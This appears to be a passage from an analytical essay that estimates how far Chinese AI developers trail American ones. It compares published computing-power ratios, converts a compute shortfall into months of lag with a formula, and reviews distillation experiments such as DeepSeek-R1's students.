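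If the United States produces 50 to 100 times as much computing power as China but can use only ten times as much, China makes only about 10% to 20% of what it uses. But 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027, leaving a third for everything else. One likely reason for the difference is that Huawei chips with TSMC dies count as Chinese chips but not as Chinese production. Huawei's output may also grow by then.

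### Why the published ratios differ

The lowest ratio comes from the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and scenarios about AI. It estimated that the United States had 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China had 15%, a ratio of five. The estimate counts all of each country's advanced AI chips, regardless of who used them or for what purpose.

War on the Rocks repeated nearly the same shares in June 2026, and Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the American share at 74%. These figures are old and may well come from the same surveys of large data centres, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. IFP's national ratio of ten, from August 2026, may be higher because American companies have bought chips faster since then, although the AI Futures Project had expected the shares to stay about the same through 2027. IFP and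 the AI Futures Project may also have counted differently.

National ratios also depend on how rented chips are counted. A chip that an American company owns in Malaysia and rents to Tencent could count as American, Malaysian or Chinese. In the AI Futures Project's figures, the rest of the world has 10% of the chips. If Chinese companies were using half of those, and the estimate hadn't counted them as Chinese, including them would raise China's share to 20% and lower the ratio to 3.75.

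Even if America has five times as much computing power as China, the gap between individual companies can be much larger. The AI Futures Project estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5% to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. By those figures, OpenAI had at least five to ten times as much as DeepSeek, and Google had at least 15 times as much (though Google did not use all of it for AI). Google alone had about as much as all of China. Hindustan Times reports that each of America's tech giants has a larger number of advanced chips than all its Chinese competitors combined.

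Epoch AI compares companies by their spending on computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more. If the two Chinese companies spent equal amounts, Anthropic spent more than 20 times as much as either. But MiniMax and Zhipu AI are startups, and a comparison with Alibaba or ByteDance would probably give a smaller ratio.

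Spending also differs from computing power because prices differ. The AI Futures Project estimates that export controls make computing power about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. If so, a tenfold difference in spending would be a 16-fold difference in computing power. (The match with IFP's ratio is a coincidence.) Investment ratios differ even more from chip ratios, because private investment also pays for salaries, offices and companies that never train a large model, and it excludes state funding. Stanford's AI Index found that private AI investment in the United States was 23 times China's, at $285.9 billion against $12.4 billion, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

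Sources disagree about what IFP's figure of 16 refers to. 80,000 Hours says that the United States has 16 times China's AI computing power. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* says that the top American developers have 16 times as much as the Chinese developers, including what the Chinese developers rent abroad. ChinaTalk's description is almost certainly right, because it is more specific and IFP's own figure for the two countries is 10. The two figures are consistent if the top American developers' share of American computing power is 1.6 times the Chinese developers' share of Chinese computing power. That seems plausible, given how much larger Google's and OpenAI's shares were than DeepSeek's.

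| Ratio | Source | Who is compared | What is counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | AI Futures Project | Countries | Advanced chips in 2024 |
| About 10 | IFP | Countries | Computing power each can use, 2026 |
| Over 10 | Epoch AI | Anthropic against MiniMax and Zhipu combined | Spending on computing power in 2025 |
| About 16 | IFP, according to ChinaTalk | Leading developers | Computing power they can use, with rentals |
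| 23 | The Next Web | Countries | Private AI investment |
| 50 to 100 | IFP | Countries | Production of computing power |

Even a ratio between developers depends on which companies are on each side. If four American companies together have 16 times as much computing power as eight Chinese ones, the average American company has 32 times as much as the average Chinese one. The ratio could also change if companies pooled their existing chips. In a scenario from the AI Futures Project, China puts two-thirds of its chips into one national project. That project has 10% of the world's computing power and the leading American company has 15% to 20%, so the ratio between the two is at most two, even though the ratio between the countries is still five.

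### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The most famous figure about Chinese computing power is the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model in December 2024. The figure led to claims that Chinese developers barely needed chips, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

DeepSeek's technical report calculates a cost of $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. This covers only the final training run, which produced the released version. The report says that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of serving customers.

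According to the AI Futures Project, later analysis put DeepSeek's real cost at about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times the $5.6 million it would cost to rent chips for one training run. The larger figure probably isn't the cost of V3 either, and is closer to the cost of all of DeepSeek's hardware. The AI Futures Project explains the figure by saying that DeepSeek bought a large number of chips just before export controls took effect, and that a company can use its chips for years on many models.

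Comparing a Chinese developer's final training run with an American company's annual budget exaggerates the gap in computing power. If the American company spent $5.6 billion a year on computing power, DeepSeek would seem to have a thousandth as much. Comparing single runs gives a much smaller gap. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model based on V3, took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and its speculative guess for OpenAI's o1 is 4 × 10²⁵, ten times as many.

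### Why research budgets matter more than final runs

Comparing final runs can understate the shortage because a developer with less computing power can use a larger share of it for the final run and cut back elsewhere. Suppose an American company has 1,600 units of computing power and uses 10% of them for its final run, while a Chinese company has 100 units and uses 16%. The American company's final run is 10 times as large (160 units against 16), but the company has about 17 times as much computing power left for everything else (1,440 units against 84).

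A country's total supply also has little to do with whether one of its companies can complete a single training run. The 400,000 chips that Huawei wanted to make in 2025 could in theory perform about 10²⁸ operations a year, according to Blablová and Rahman, or 2,500 times what Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek-R1. Even at a tenth of their theoretical speed, they could do 250 such runs a year. In practice, dozens of developers share the chips, many chips have defects, and a large part of the capacity goes to customers. But the comparison helps explain how Chinese companies can release impressive models despite being very short of chips.

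The shortage affects the experiments before the final run more than the final run itself. These experiments use so much computing power that a developer can't easily make up for missing chips by hiring more researchers. OpenAI spends about six times as much on computing power as on staff, according to the AI Futures Project. In the project's model of AI research, multiplying the number of top researchers by 1,000 makes progress only 25 times faster, because the researchers run short of computing power for their experiments. This result is modelled rather than observed, but its direction is hard to dispute.

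MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) had to disclose their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and those disclosures provide the evidence that they too spend mostly on experiments. Epoch AI compared each company's spending with the computing power used to train the models it released one quarter later, because companies pay to develop a model months before releasing it. If copying American methods had removed the need for experiments, final training runs would have taken up most of their budgets.

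The ideal ratio would therefore compare the computing power that leading developers on each side use for research and training, leaving out what they use to serve customers. IFP's 16 is the closest published figure, but it may be somewhat too high, because American companies have many more paying customers and may use a larger share of their computing power to serve them. According to 80,000 Hours, the six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. If American developers used 45% of their computing power for customers and Chinese developers used 30%, a ratio of 16 in total computing power would mean a ratio of 12.6 in computing power for research and training. These percentages are illustrative, but both are below half, which is consistent with IFP's statement that leading AI companies now use more of their computing power to develop new models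 than to serve customers.

Chinese developers also learn from one another's published models. When DeepSeek finds a more efficient method, Moonshot doesn't need to repeat all the experiments behind it. To that extent they pool their computing power for research, so comparing individual Chinese and American companies exaggerates the Chinese disadvantage. American developers also learn from each other, through departing employees and gossip, but they publish less.

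Other factors suggest a larger gap. Chips with unreliable software do less useful research than their H100-equivalents suggest, and a startup like MiniMax or Zhipu has far less computing power than the Chinese giants. A reasonable range for the research ratio between leading developers is 10 to 20, with 16 as a working figure. Going from 10 to 20 is one doubling, which adds about three months to the expected lag at 3.25 months per doubling.

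## Converting a computing shortfall into months of delay

A developer with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power is roughly where the leader was some time ago, and the length of the delay depends on how fast the leader's computing power has been growing. The follower is one year behind if the leader's computing power grows 16-fold every year, and four years behind if it only doubles every year.

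The resource to track is effective compute, which Epoch AI defines as physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. "Methods" here includes training data as well as algorithms. If methods become three times as efficient in a year, 10 units of compute can train a model that would have needed 30 units a year earlier. The growth factor, g, is the multiple by which the frontier's effective compute grows in a year.

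### The formula

Call the leader's effective compute today E. L months ago it was E / g^(L/12). A follower with the same methods and 1/R of the physical compute has E / R today. The follower trails by L months if those two amounts are equal, which means that g^(L/12) = R. Solving for L gives

L = 12 × ln(R) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose R is 16, g is 12.9, and the leader had 100 units of effective compute in January 2026. In January 2027 the leader has 1,290 units and the follower has a sixteenth of that, about 81. The leader last had 81 units in December 2025, 13 months earlier.

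A ratio of 16 produces IFP's 13 months, or 3.25 months for each doubling of R, only if g is about 12.9.

The formula rests on five assumptions:

- Capability depends only on effective compute.
- Both sides have the same methods at the same time.
- A better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale.
- R and g refer to the same kind of compute.
- The frontier has grown at a steady rate for at least as long as the lag.

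If R changes, the lag changes too. Stanford's AI Index found that the compute used to train the largest Chinese language models had grown about threefold a year since late 2021, compared with fivefold a year in the rest of the world since 2018, according to The Independent's *China rapidly closing gap in race to human-level AI, report says* (2025). If those rates continued, R would rise by two-thirds every year and the expected lag would grow by 2.4 months a year. Epoch AI agrees that the gap in training compute has widened, but guesses, with low confidence, that the gap in total compute has stayed about the same.

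### How fast the frontier grows

Estimates of growth in physical compute are fairly close. The AI Index figure is fivefold a year, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites 4.1-fold a year for notable models. If methods never improved, g would be 5 and a 16-fold shortfall would cause a delay of 20.7 months.

Estimates of progress in methods vary much more. The best-known study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), finds that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues can account for 2.1-fold a year over the same period. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a main estimate of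 sixfold. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The highest estimates are in Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which finds 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on how he averages his results.

This table shows what each estimate would mean for a 16-fold shortfall if physical compute grows fivefold a year.

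| Yearly gain from methods | Source of the gain | g | Expected lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Physical compute alone | 5 | 20.7 months |
| 2.1 | Gundlach and colleagues | 10.5 | 14.1 months |
| 3 | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 15 | 12.3 months |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 30 | 9.8 months |
| 10 | Epoch AI | 50 | 8.5 months |
| 16 | Scher, median | 80 | 7.6 months |
| 60 | Scher, weighted average | 300 | 5.8 months |

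IFP's 13-month figure corresponds to the older, lower estimates of progress in methods. In the bottom row, the chip shortage alone would cause a shorter lag than analysts observe, which would leave no offset to attribute to distillation. The choice of g therefore matters more than any plausible error in R.

The estimates vary so much because the data are poor. Companies rarely publish how much compute they used, and benchmarks go out of date too quickly to support a long data series. The estimates also depend on statistical assumptions. One earlier study assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given time, and Epoch AI concedes that dropping this assumption could reduce the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

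An analyst can also do the conversion without estimating g. Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, find that the frontier has risen by 0.55 units a year on their own scale, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Dividing the number of units gained from a doubling of compute, with methods held fixed, by 0.55 would give the delay in years per doubling. IFP's 3.25 months per doubling implies a gain of about 0.15 units, so a 16-fold shortfall would lower capability by 0.6 units, slightly more than the gap between the two GPT models. But the gain per doubling is as uncertain as g. Scher notes that Ho and colleagues estimated it from 12 models, all from three generations of Llama.

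Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses a rougher conversion, equating a tenfold advantage in compute with one to two years. The blog post bases this part mostly on personal conversations. Its estimate implies a g between 3.2 and 10, and a lag of 14 to 29 months at a ratio of 16. The 29-month lag is hard to defend, because it would require the frontier's effective compute to have grown more slowly than its physical compute.

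### Why catch-up progress can count distillation twice

Scher's high estimates measure catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls after someone first reaches it. Progress at the frontier is instead the gain in the best models' capability that comes from better methods, for a given growth in compute.

To measure catch-up progress, Scher took models from 2023 to 2025 and sorted them by their score on the Artificial Analysis index. For each of several score thresholds, he picked out the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and 57-fold in his weighted average, which he rounds to 60. The individual lines range from twofold to 30,000-fold. As a check, he compared two Alibaba models released seven and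 a half months apart. The newer one scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute, a reduction of roughly 40-fold a year.

Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the Rosetta Stone paper, argued in the comments that two models known to be inefficient, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were largely responsible for the result. When Scher removed them, the average fell to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16, and Shah withdrew the objection. He still thinks the figures are too high, partly because newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks. Reasoning models also shift some computing from training to answering, which Scher's measure does not count. But Shah agrees that threefold is too low for catch-up, and his own forecast implied about 13-fold for the following year.

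Distillation can make catch-up fast. Scher deliberately keeps distilled models in his data, which suits his purpose because he wants to know how quickly capabilities become cheap enough for others to reproduce.

Putting that catch-up rate into the formula for L is a mistake, because L is supposed to be the lag without distillation. Suppose frontier methods really improve threefold a year, but distillation makes the rate look like 16-fold. The correct lag without distillation is 12.3 months, so if the observed gap is 6.5 months, distillation and similar factors account for 5.8. Using the catch-up rate gives a lag of 7.6 months instead, which attributes only 1.1 months to those factors. This understates their effect because distillation has already shortened the 7.6-month figure. Subtracting a separate estimate of distillation's benefit from that figure would count the benefit twice and make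 the predicted gap far too short.

Epoch AI points out another problem with treating distillation as growth in effective compute. Distillation can reproduce the best existing model with less compute, but it does not let anyone go beyond that model. It therefore should not be included in g, which describes how fast the best models advance.

Leaving out distilled models may not lower the estimate much. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude them from their main analysis, and got similar results when they included them. This evidence is limited because companies often don't disclose whether they distilled a model, so some distilled models presumably remained in the main analysis.

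A twofold to sixfold yearly gain from methods is better supported as an input to the formula than a gain of 16-fold or more. At a computing ratio of 16, this range gives a lag of about 10 to 14 months, and IFP's figure of 13 months is towards the upper end. A tenfold yearly gain, which gives a lag of 8.5 months, is still possible because most of the lower estimates leave out post-training.

### Whether methods spread freely

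American companies keep many of their methods secret. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tries to measure separately the gains from each developer's own methods and the gains all developers share. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by a factor of 50. Proprietary methods and shared progress contributed equally to this drop. At the frontier, however, the paper finds that compute matters more than secret methods, which mostly help developers build smaller and cheaper models.

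If methods reach the follower late, its effective shortfall is larger than R. If methods improve a-fold each year and the follower gets them d months late, the lag grows by d × ln(a) / ln(g) months. When a is 3 and g is 15, each month of delay adds about 0.4 months to the lag.

The delay could easily be several months. A group of academics took seven months to nearly reproduce AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, and a delay of that length would add 2.8 months to the lag. Epoch AI also notes that even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it. That alone would add 1.2 months.

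According to Astral Codex Ten, most advances in the United States or China quickly spread to the other country or get stolen. That may be true of the main ideas, but Chinese developers probably don't know everything that OpenAI and Google have learned from failed experiments. If American companies become more secretive, the delay will grow. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with small budgets catch up, acknowledges that secrecy could slow them substantially. In its model, they still catch up in the long run as long as some progress is still shared.

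### Innovations that pay off only at large scale

The formula also assumes that a new method helps a small developer as much as a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this on the main improvements in language models up to 2023. They removed improvements one at a time from a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most saved less than half the compute. They also trained Transformers of different sizes alongside LSTMs, an older design. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one that took more compute.

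Extending these curves to the training budgets of 2023 gives a 3,360-fold total improvement since 2012. Measured logarithmically, 88% of it comes from two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the switch to the Transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data.

Some of what analysts measure as progress in methods may come from having more compute, which would make the estimated lag too short. Suppose everyone already uses the Transformer, nobody invents anything new, and the leader's compute grows fivefold a year. Compared with an LSTM, the leader's methods also appear to become three times as efficient each year, but only because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. An analyst would multiply the two rates, set g at 15, and expect a lag of 12.3 months. But the follower uses the Transformer too, so the leader's only advantage is its compute. The true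 lag is 20.7 months, because that is how long ago the leader had as much compute as the follower has now.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an even more extreme case, in which better algorithms help only developers with enough compute to exploit them. A Chinese company below that threshold could copy the best American algorithm and gain nothing from it until it got more chips. Some innovations seem to behave a little like this. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* reports that some methods that depend on scale showed little benefit in tests, or even hurt performance, although the Transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale.

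The evidence for scale dependence has weaknesses. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from small experiments to training runs about 100,000 times larger, and they did not test improvements in data or post-training. *Algorithmic progress in language models* looked for the same effect in data on published models and found it negligible. Epoch AI adds that capabilities improved over a recent year in which training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. Still, to the extent that scale dependence is real, the expected lag is longer than the table suggests.

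### Research compute or the final training run

IFP's ratio of 16 compares all the compute that leading developers can use, while the growth rates of 4.1 and 5 describe training runs for individual models. The formula is valid only if the ratio and the growth rate measure the same kind of compute. If American developers' total compute were growing only threefold a year, and methods were improving threefold a year as well, g would be 9 and the lag would be 15.1 months. If the lag depends on final training runs instead, R might be closer to 10, as in Epoch's comparison of DeepSeek-R1 with o1, and a g of 12.9 would give a lag of 10.8 months.

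Whether research compute or final-run compute matters more depends partly on how freely methods spread. Developers use research compute to find methods, then use those methods in a final run to produce a model. If Chinese developers could copy every American method immediately, they could skip most of the research, and only the size of their final runs would hold them back. MiniMax's and Zhipu AI's heavy spending on experiments suggests that they can't. This favours using research compute, and a ratio nearer 16 than 10.

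### The shift to reinforcement learning

The historical relation between compute and capability is based mostly on pre-training, but American companies no longer use most of their compute for that. Epoch AI says there is too little public data on post-training compute to estimate a reliable trend. Scher generally leaves post-training out of his compute figures because he judged it to be small for most of the models he studied, but that would be a poor assumption for a frontier model in late 2026.

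The shift itself may have temporarily raised g. Hindustan Times reports that reinforcement learning's share of American compute rose from a twentieth to more than half in under three years. That rise multiplied compute for reinforcement learning by about 2.4 a year, on top of the growth in total compute. If total compute was growing fivefold a year, compute for reinforcement learning was growing about 12-fold. Ignoring progress in methods, a 16-fold shortfall in reinforcement learning compute would then mean a delay of 13.4 months, compared with 20.7 months at fivefold growth. The share is already above half and can at most double again, so this source of growth is nearly exhausted. Unless something else speeds up the frontier, the same shortage of chips will mean a longer delay.

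The arrival of reasoning models had a similar effect. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first of them improved results on mathematics and science tests about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have. Such a jump raises the measured growth rate for a year or so but is of little use in predicting growth the year after. Chinese developers reproduced reasoning models within months, making a large gain in capability all at once, and a formula that assumes steady growth cannot predict how long such a gain will take.

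### Whether scarcity makes developers more efficient

Some people argue that a shortage of chips forces Chinese developers to invent better methods. Hampton (2025), in *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?*, points out that better algorithms have contributed about half as much to progress in language models as additional compute, and that China publishes more papers on machine learning than any other country. *AI Under Heaven* says that Chinese developers lead the world in research on efficiency, and cites DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention as an example. A company with small training runs also loses less when a risky idea fails, so it can try ideas that a company with enormous runs would avoid.

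If this argument is right, it undermines the case that distillation matters. A follower whose methods are four times as efficient as the leader's has an effective computing ratio of 4 instead of 16. Even without distillation, the expected lag falls from 13 months to 6.5, which is about what analysts observe.

Epoch AI doubts that companies with less compute innovate faster, since they can test fewer ideas. Companies with more compute can also pay researchers more. Early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice DeepSeek's after adjusting for the cost of living. Google and OpenAI, which have plenty of compute, produced modern Transformer-based language models, the scaling laws that guide their training, and the first reasoning models. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) adds that if scarcity produced better innovation, startups with few chips would be leading the field. Astral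 Codex Ten goes further, saying that Chinese models are no more efficient than American ones and that most claims otherwise come from miscounting chips.

The scarcity argument is probably partly true. Epoch AI suspects that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and ByteDance's Doubao Pro were inefficient for their size, and neither company is short of chips by its own country's standards. But an efficient method shortens the lag only while the leader doesn't use it. To explain the observed gap without distillation, Chinese developers would need to keep a fourfold efficiency advantage that their American rivals, who read their papers, could not copy.

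## Experiments on how much computing power distillation saves

The distillation multiplier, D, is the factor by which distillation cuts the compute a developer needs. Several published experiments measure D, or something close to it, for smaller models, but none measures it for a leading Chinese model.

### Converting scores into compute

To calculate D, an analyst plots a curve of score against training compute for undistilled models. The analyst then finds the amount of compute at which the curve reaches the distilled student's score, and divides it by the compute the student used.

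Suppose undistilled models gain 10 percentage points on a test each time their compute rises tenfold, and distillation adds 15 points to a student's score. An undistilled model would need 10^1.5, or about 32, times as much compute to gain those 15 points. On another test, where tenfold compute brings 20 points, the same 15 points are worth only 10^0.75, or 5.6, times the compute. In general,

D = 10^(gain from distillation / gain from tenfold compute)

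A test on which extra compute barely helps will therefore produce an enormous D, even if distillation adds only a few points.

The result also depends on which training methods the undistilled model can use. Learning to solve contest problems may take a vast amount of compute with additional pre-training alone, but much less if reinforcement learning is also allowed. The teacher required compute too, but D excludes it because, when a Chinese developer distils an American model, that compute came from someone else's chips.

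### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

DeepSeek ran the best-known experiment, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), with its own reasoning model R1 as the teacher. An intermediate version of R1 answered each prompt in a large set several times, and DeepSeek kept only the correct and readable answers, with their reasoning traces. After DeepSeek added some general examples, such as writing and translation, the dataset had 804,745 examples, three-quarters of them about mathematics or programming. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, for a total of 4.3 billion.

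DeepSeek then fine-tuned six open models on this data, without reinforcement learning. Four were from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and two from Meta's Llama family. For comparison, it trained the Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) by reinforcement learning alone, without R1's answers.

| Model | AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | MATH-500 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
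|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Distilled, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Distilled, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Distilled, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Reinforcement learning alone, 32 billion | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
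| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

Fine-tuning the students took very little computing power. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, and DeepSeek went through the data two or three times. For the 32-billion-parameter student, that comes to about 2 × 10²¹ operations, a two-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for R1 itself. This figure excludes Alibaba's pre-training, which the student still needed.

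Smaller students retained less of the teacher's ability, and how much they retained varied by test. The smallest student scored 86% as high as R1 on MATH-500 but only 36% as high on AIME. It beat GPT-4o, a far more capable model overall, on both mathematics tests, but did much worse in science and programming. Someone who tested it only on mathematics would greatly overestimate what it had learned.

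A student's performance depends on which model it starts from as well as on its size. The Llama student with 70 billion parameters scored 70.0% on AIME, slightly below the Qwen student, which has fewer than half as many parameters.

### What Epoch concludes from the scores

Epoch AI used DeepSeek's results to estimate how much pre-training compute distillation saves. It found that the distilled models needed several times less compute to reach their GPQA scores and "multiple orders of magnitude less" to reach their MATH scores. Epoch considers the difference between the two results suspicious and warns against relying on any single benchmark.

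The two tests can give such different results because their scores depend differently on compute and training data. R1's answers were mostly about mathematics and programming, so they taught the students the kind of reasoning that MATH requires. GPQA also requires knowledge of physics, chemistry and biology, which a model learns mainly in pre-training, and four billion tokens of worked solutions can't replace much of that.

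Epoch's notes describe the students as learning from the teacher's probabilities, but *DeepSeek-R1* and a later survey, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), describe ordinary fine-tuning on generated text. The experiment therefore resembles the position of a Chinese developer using a closed American model more closely than Epoch assumed. Its conditions were still more favourable than that developer's in one important way, because the students were trained on R1's full reasoning traces, which American companies now hide.

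To get a broader measure, Epoch looked for cases where a distilled model kept about 95% of the original model's performance across many subjects. One case is the "mini" models that OpenAI distils from its larger ones. Judging by their speed, Epoch thinks they plausibly have several times fewer parameters. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. However, the mini models do noticeably worse on tests that require a lot of factual recall, and OpenAI can train them on the larger models' output probabilities.

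The other case is Olmo 3, an open American model that outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. For models of equal size, training compute is proportional to tokens, so Olmo 3 used a sixth of the compute. Epoch treats this sixfold saving as an upper bound on what distillation contributed, because Olmo 3's developers also improved other parts of the training.

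The factor of six is an upper bound only if the competing models were not distilled. If they were, the comparison measures how much better Olmo 3's whole recipe was than theirs, and the effect of distillation could be larger or smaller. The token count also leaves out the computing power used to produce the data. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3 and writes Interconnects, says his team used millions of hours of chip time on a supercomputer, plus cloud credits, to generate synthetic data. A developer that buys its answers from an American company does not need that computing power, and the factor of six does not include this saving.

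Epoch's overall guess, which it calls weak, is that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap "several times" without closing it.

### Using reinforcement learning as the baseline

Epoch's MATH figure compares distillation with additional pre-training. A developer that lost access to American models could do its own reinforcement learning as well as pre-train longer. DeepSeek's comparison student shows how well reinforcement learning works at a small scale.

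The student trained by reinforcement learning went through more than 10,000 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step. That is over five million attempts, more than six times the number of examples the distilled students received. This student still scored lower than the distilled student of the same size on every test, with gaps of 2.7 points on MATH-500 and 25.6 on AIME.

These scores also give a rough estimate of D. On GPQA, the student trained by reinforcement learning scored 55.0%, between the scores of the distilled students with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale of size suggests that a distilled model with 10.5 billion parameters would have matched it, so distillation had about the same effect as tripling the model's size. The same calculation gives a factor of 4 on LiveCodeBench, 6 on MATH-500 and 7 on AIME. If Alibaba trained all its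 Qwen2.5 models on the same amount of text, pre-training compute was proportional to size, and these factors are estimates of D.

The factors for mathematics are probably too high, because the two smallest students started from versions of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics. Even so, changing the baseline reduces the saving on MATH from orders of magnitude to a single-digit factor, much closer to the saving on GPQA.

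Reinforcement learning alone does far better with a stronger starting model. DeepSeek applied it to the base version of V3, which has 671 billion parameters, without first showing it any examples of reasoning. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved on AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%, two points below the finished R1. This took 101,000 chip-hours, less than 4% of what DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run. R1-Zero's gain would also look like an enormous saving if measured against a curve of pre-training compute, even though DeepSeek obtained it without distilling reasoning traces.

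V3 may not have been completely free of distillation, however. DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages in its pre-training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which V3 could have learned from indirectly. To check whether reasoning can emerge without such exposure, DeepSeek repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that Alibaba had released before OpenAI's first reasoning model. Reinforcement learning brought it to 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. So the method does work without leaked traces, but this model remained far below the 55.5% of the distilled student of the same size. (The distilled one started from a newer Qwen model, so the two are not perfectly matched.)

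Other developers' results also favor distillation, but by very different margins. In *Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter student scores an average of 13.1 points higher than the one trained by reinforcement learning. For a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, the paper reports average scores of 60.7 with distillation and 58.9 with reinforcement learning alone, a difference of 1.8 points. An estimate of D based on Mistral's model would be much closer to 1.

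Distillation also seems to teach small models things that reinforcement learning does not. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) let models attempt each problem up to 256 times and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. Reinforcement learning made models more likely to succeed on the first try, but mostly on problems they could already solve before that training, given enough tries. But a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 could solve problems that it could not solve before distillation. The paper attributes this to new reasoning patterns learned from R1.

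### Short answers and full reasoning traces

American companies hide their models' reasoning traces, so it matters how much of distillation's benefit comes from the traces and how much from the answers. To separate the two, Boizard and colleagues had one teacher, Alibaba's 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, answer the same prompts twice, once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off. They then trained Qwen2.5 students of five sizes on one set of responses or the other, using 1.3 million general examples, and tested them on 18 benchmarks. This table gives the average scores on open-ended tasks, where a model writes out its answer instead of choosing from a list.

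| Student's parameters | Mathematics, short answers | Mathematics, full traces | General tasks, short answers | General tasks, full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 17.7 | 22.4 | 24.9 | 41.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 24.1 | 43.7 | 37.0 | 60.5 |
| 3 billion | 39.9 | 55.4 | 52.2 | 64.7 |
| 7 billion | 45.0 | 66.3 | 56.4 | 70.4 |
| 14 billion | 53.6 | 74.7 | 66.1 | 74.2 |
| Teacher | | 92.1 | | 84.4 |

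In mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter student model trained on reasoning traces did slightly better than a 14-billion-parameter one trained on short answers. A company that hides its model's traces may therefore deny a student a gain equivalent to more than a fourfold increase in size, at least in mathematics. The advantage was slightly smaller on general tasks.

The result changes when students are compared at equal fine-tuning compute instead of equal size. Traces are 5 to 20 times longer than short answers, so training on them takes more compute. With the same compute, a developer could train a larger student on short answers, which usually performed at least as well. On general multiple-choice tasks, a 7-billion-parameter student trained on short answers used a fifth of the training compute to match a 3-billion-parameter student trained on traces. Traces were competitive only on open-ended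 tasks, and mainly for students with at least 7 billion parameters.

This finding is less relevant to a developer near the frontier, because Boizard and colleagues count the compute for fine-tuning and leave out the pre-training of the original models. Choosing a larger Qwen2.5 model therefore adds no compute to their count until fine-tuning starts. A Chinese company that wanted a larger student would have to supply the compute for most of its pre-training, and the extra compute for longer examples is small by comparison. For such a company, the comparison at a fixed model size is the better guide.

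Student models that trained on short answers first and then on traces got most of the benefit when only 25% to 50% of the examples were traces.

However, both groups of students learned from a teacher. The experiment therefore measures how much more students gain from traces than from short answers. It can't be used to estimate D, which requires a student trained without distillation.

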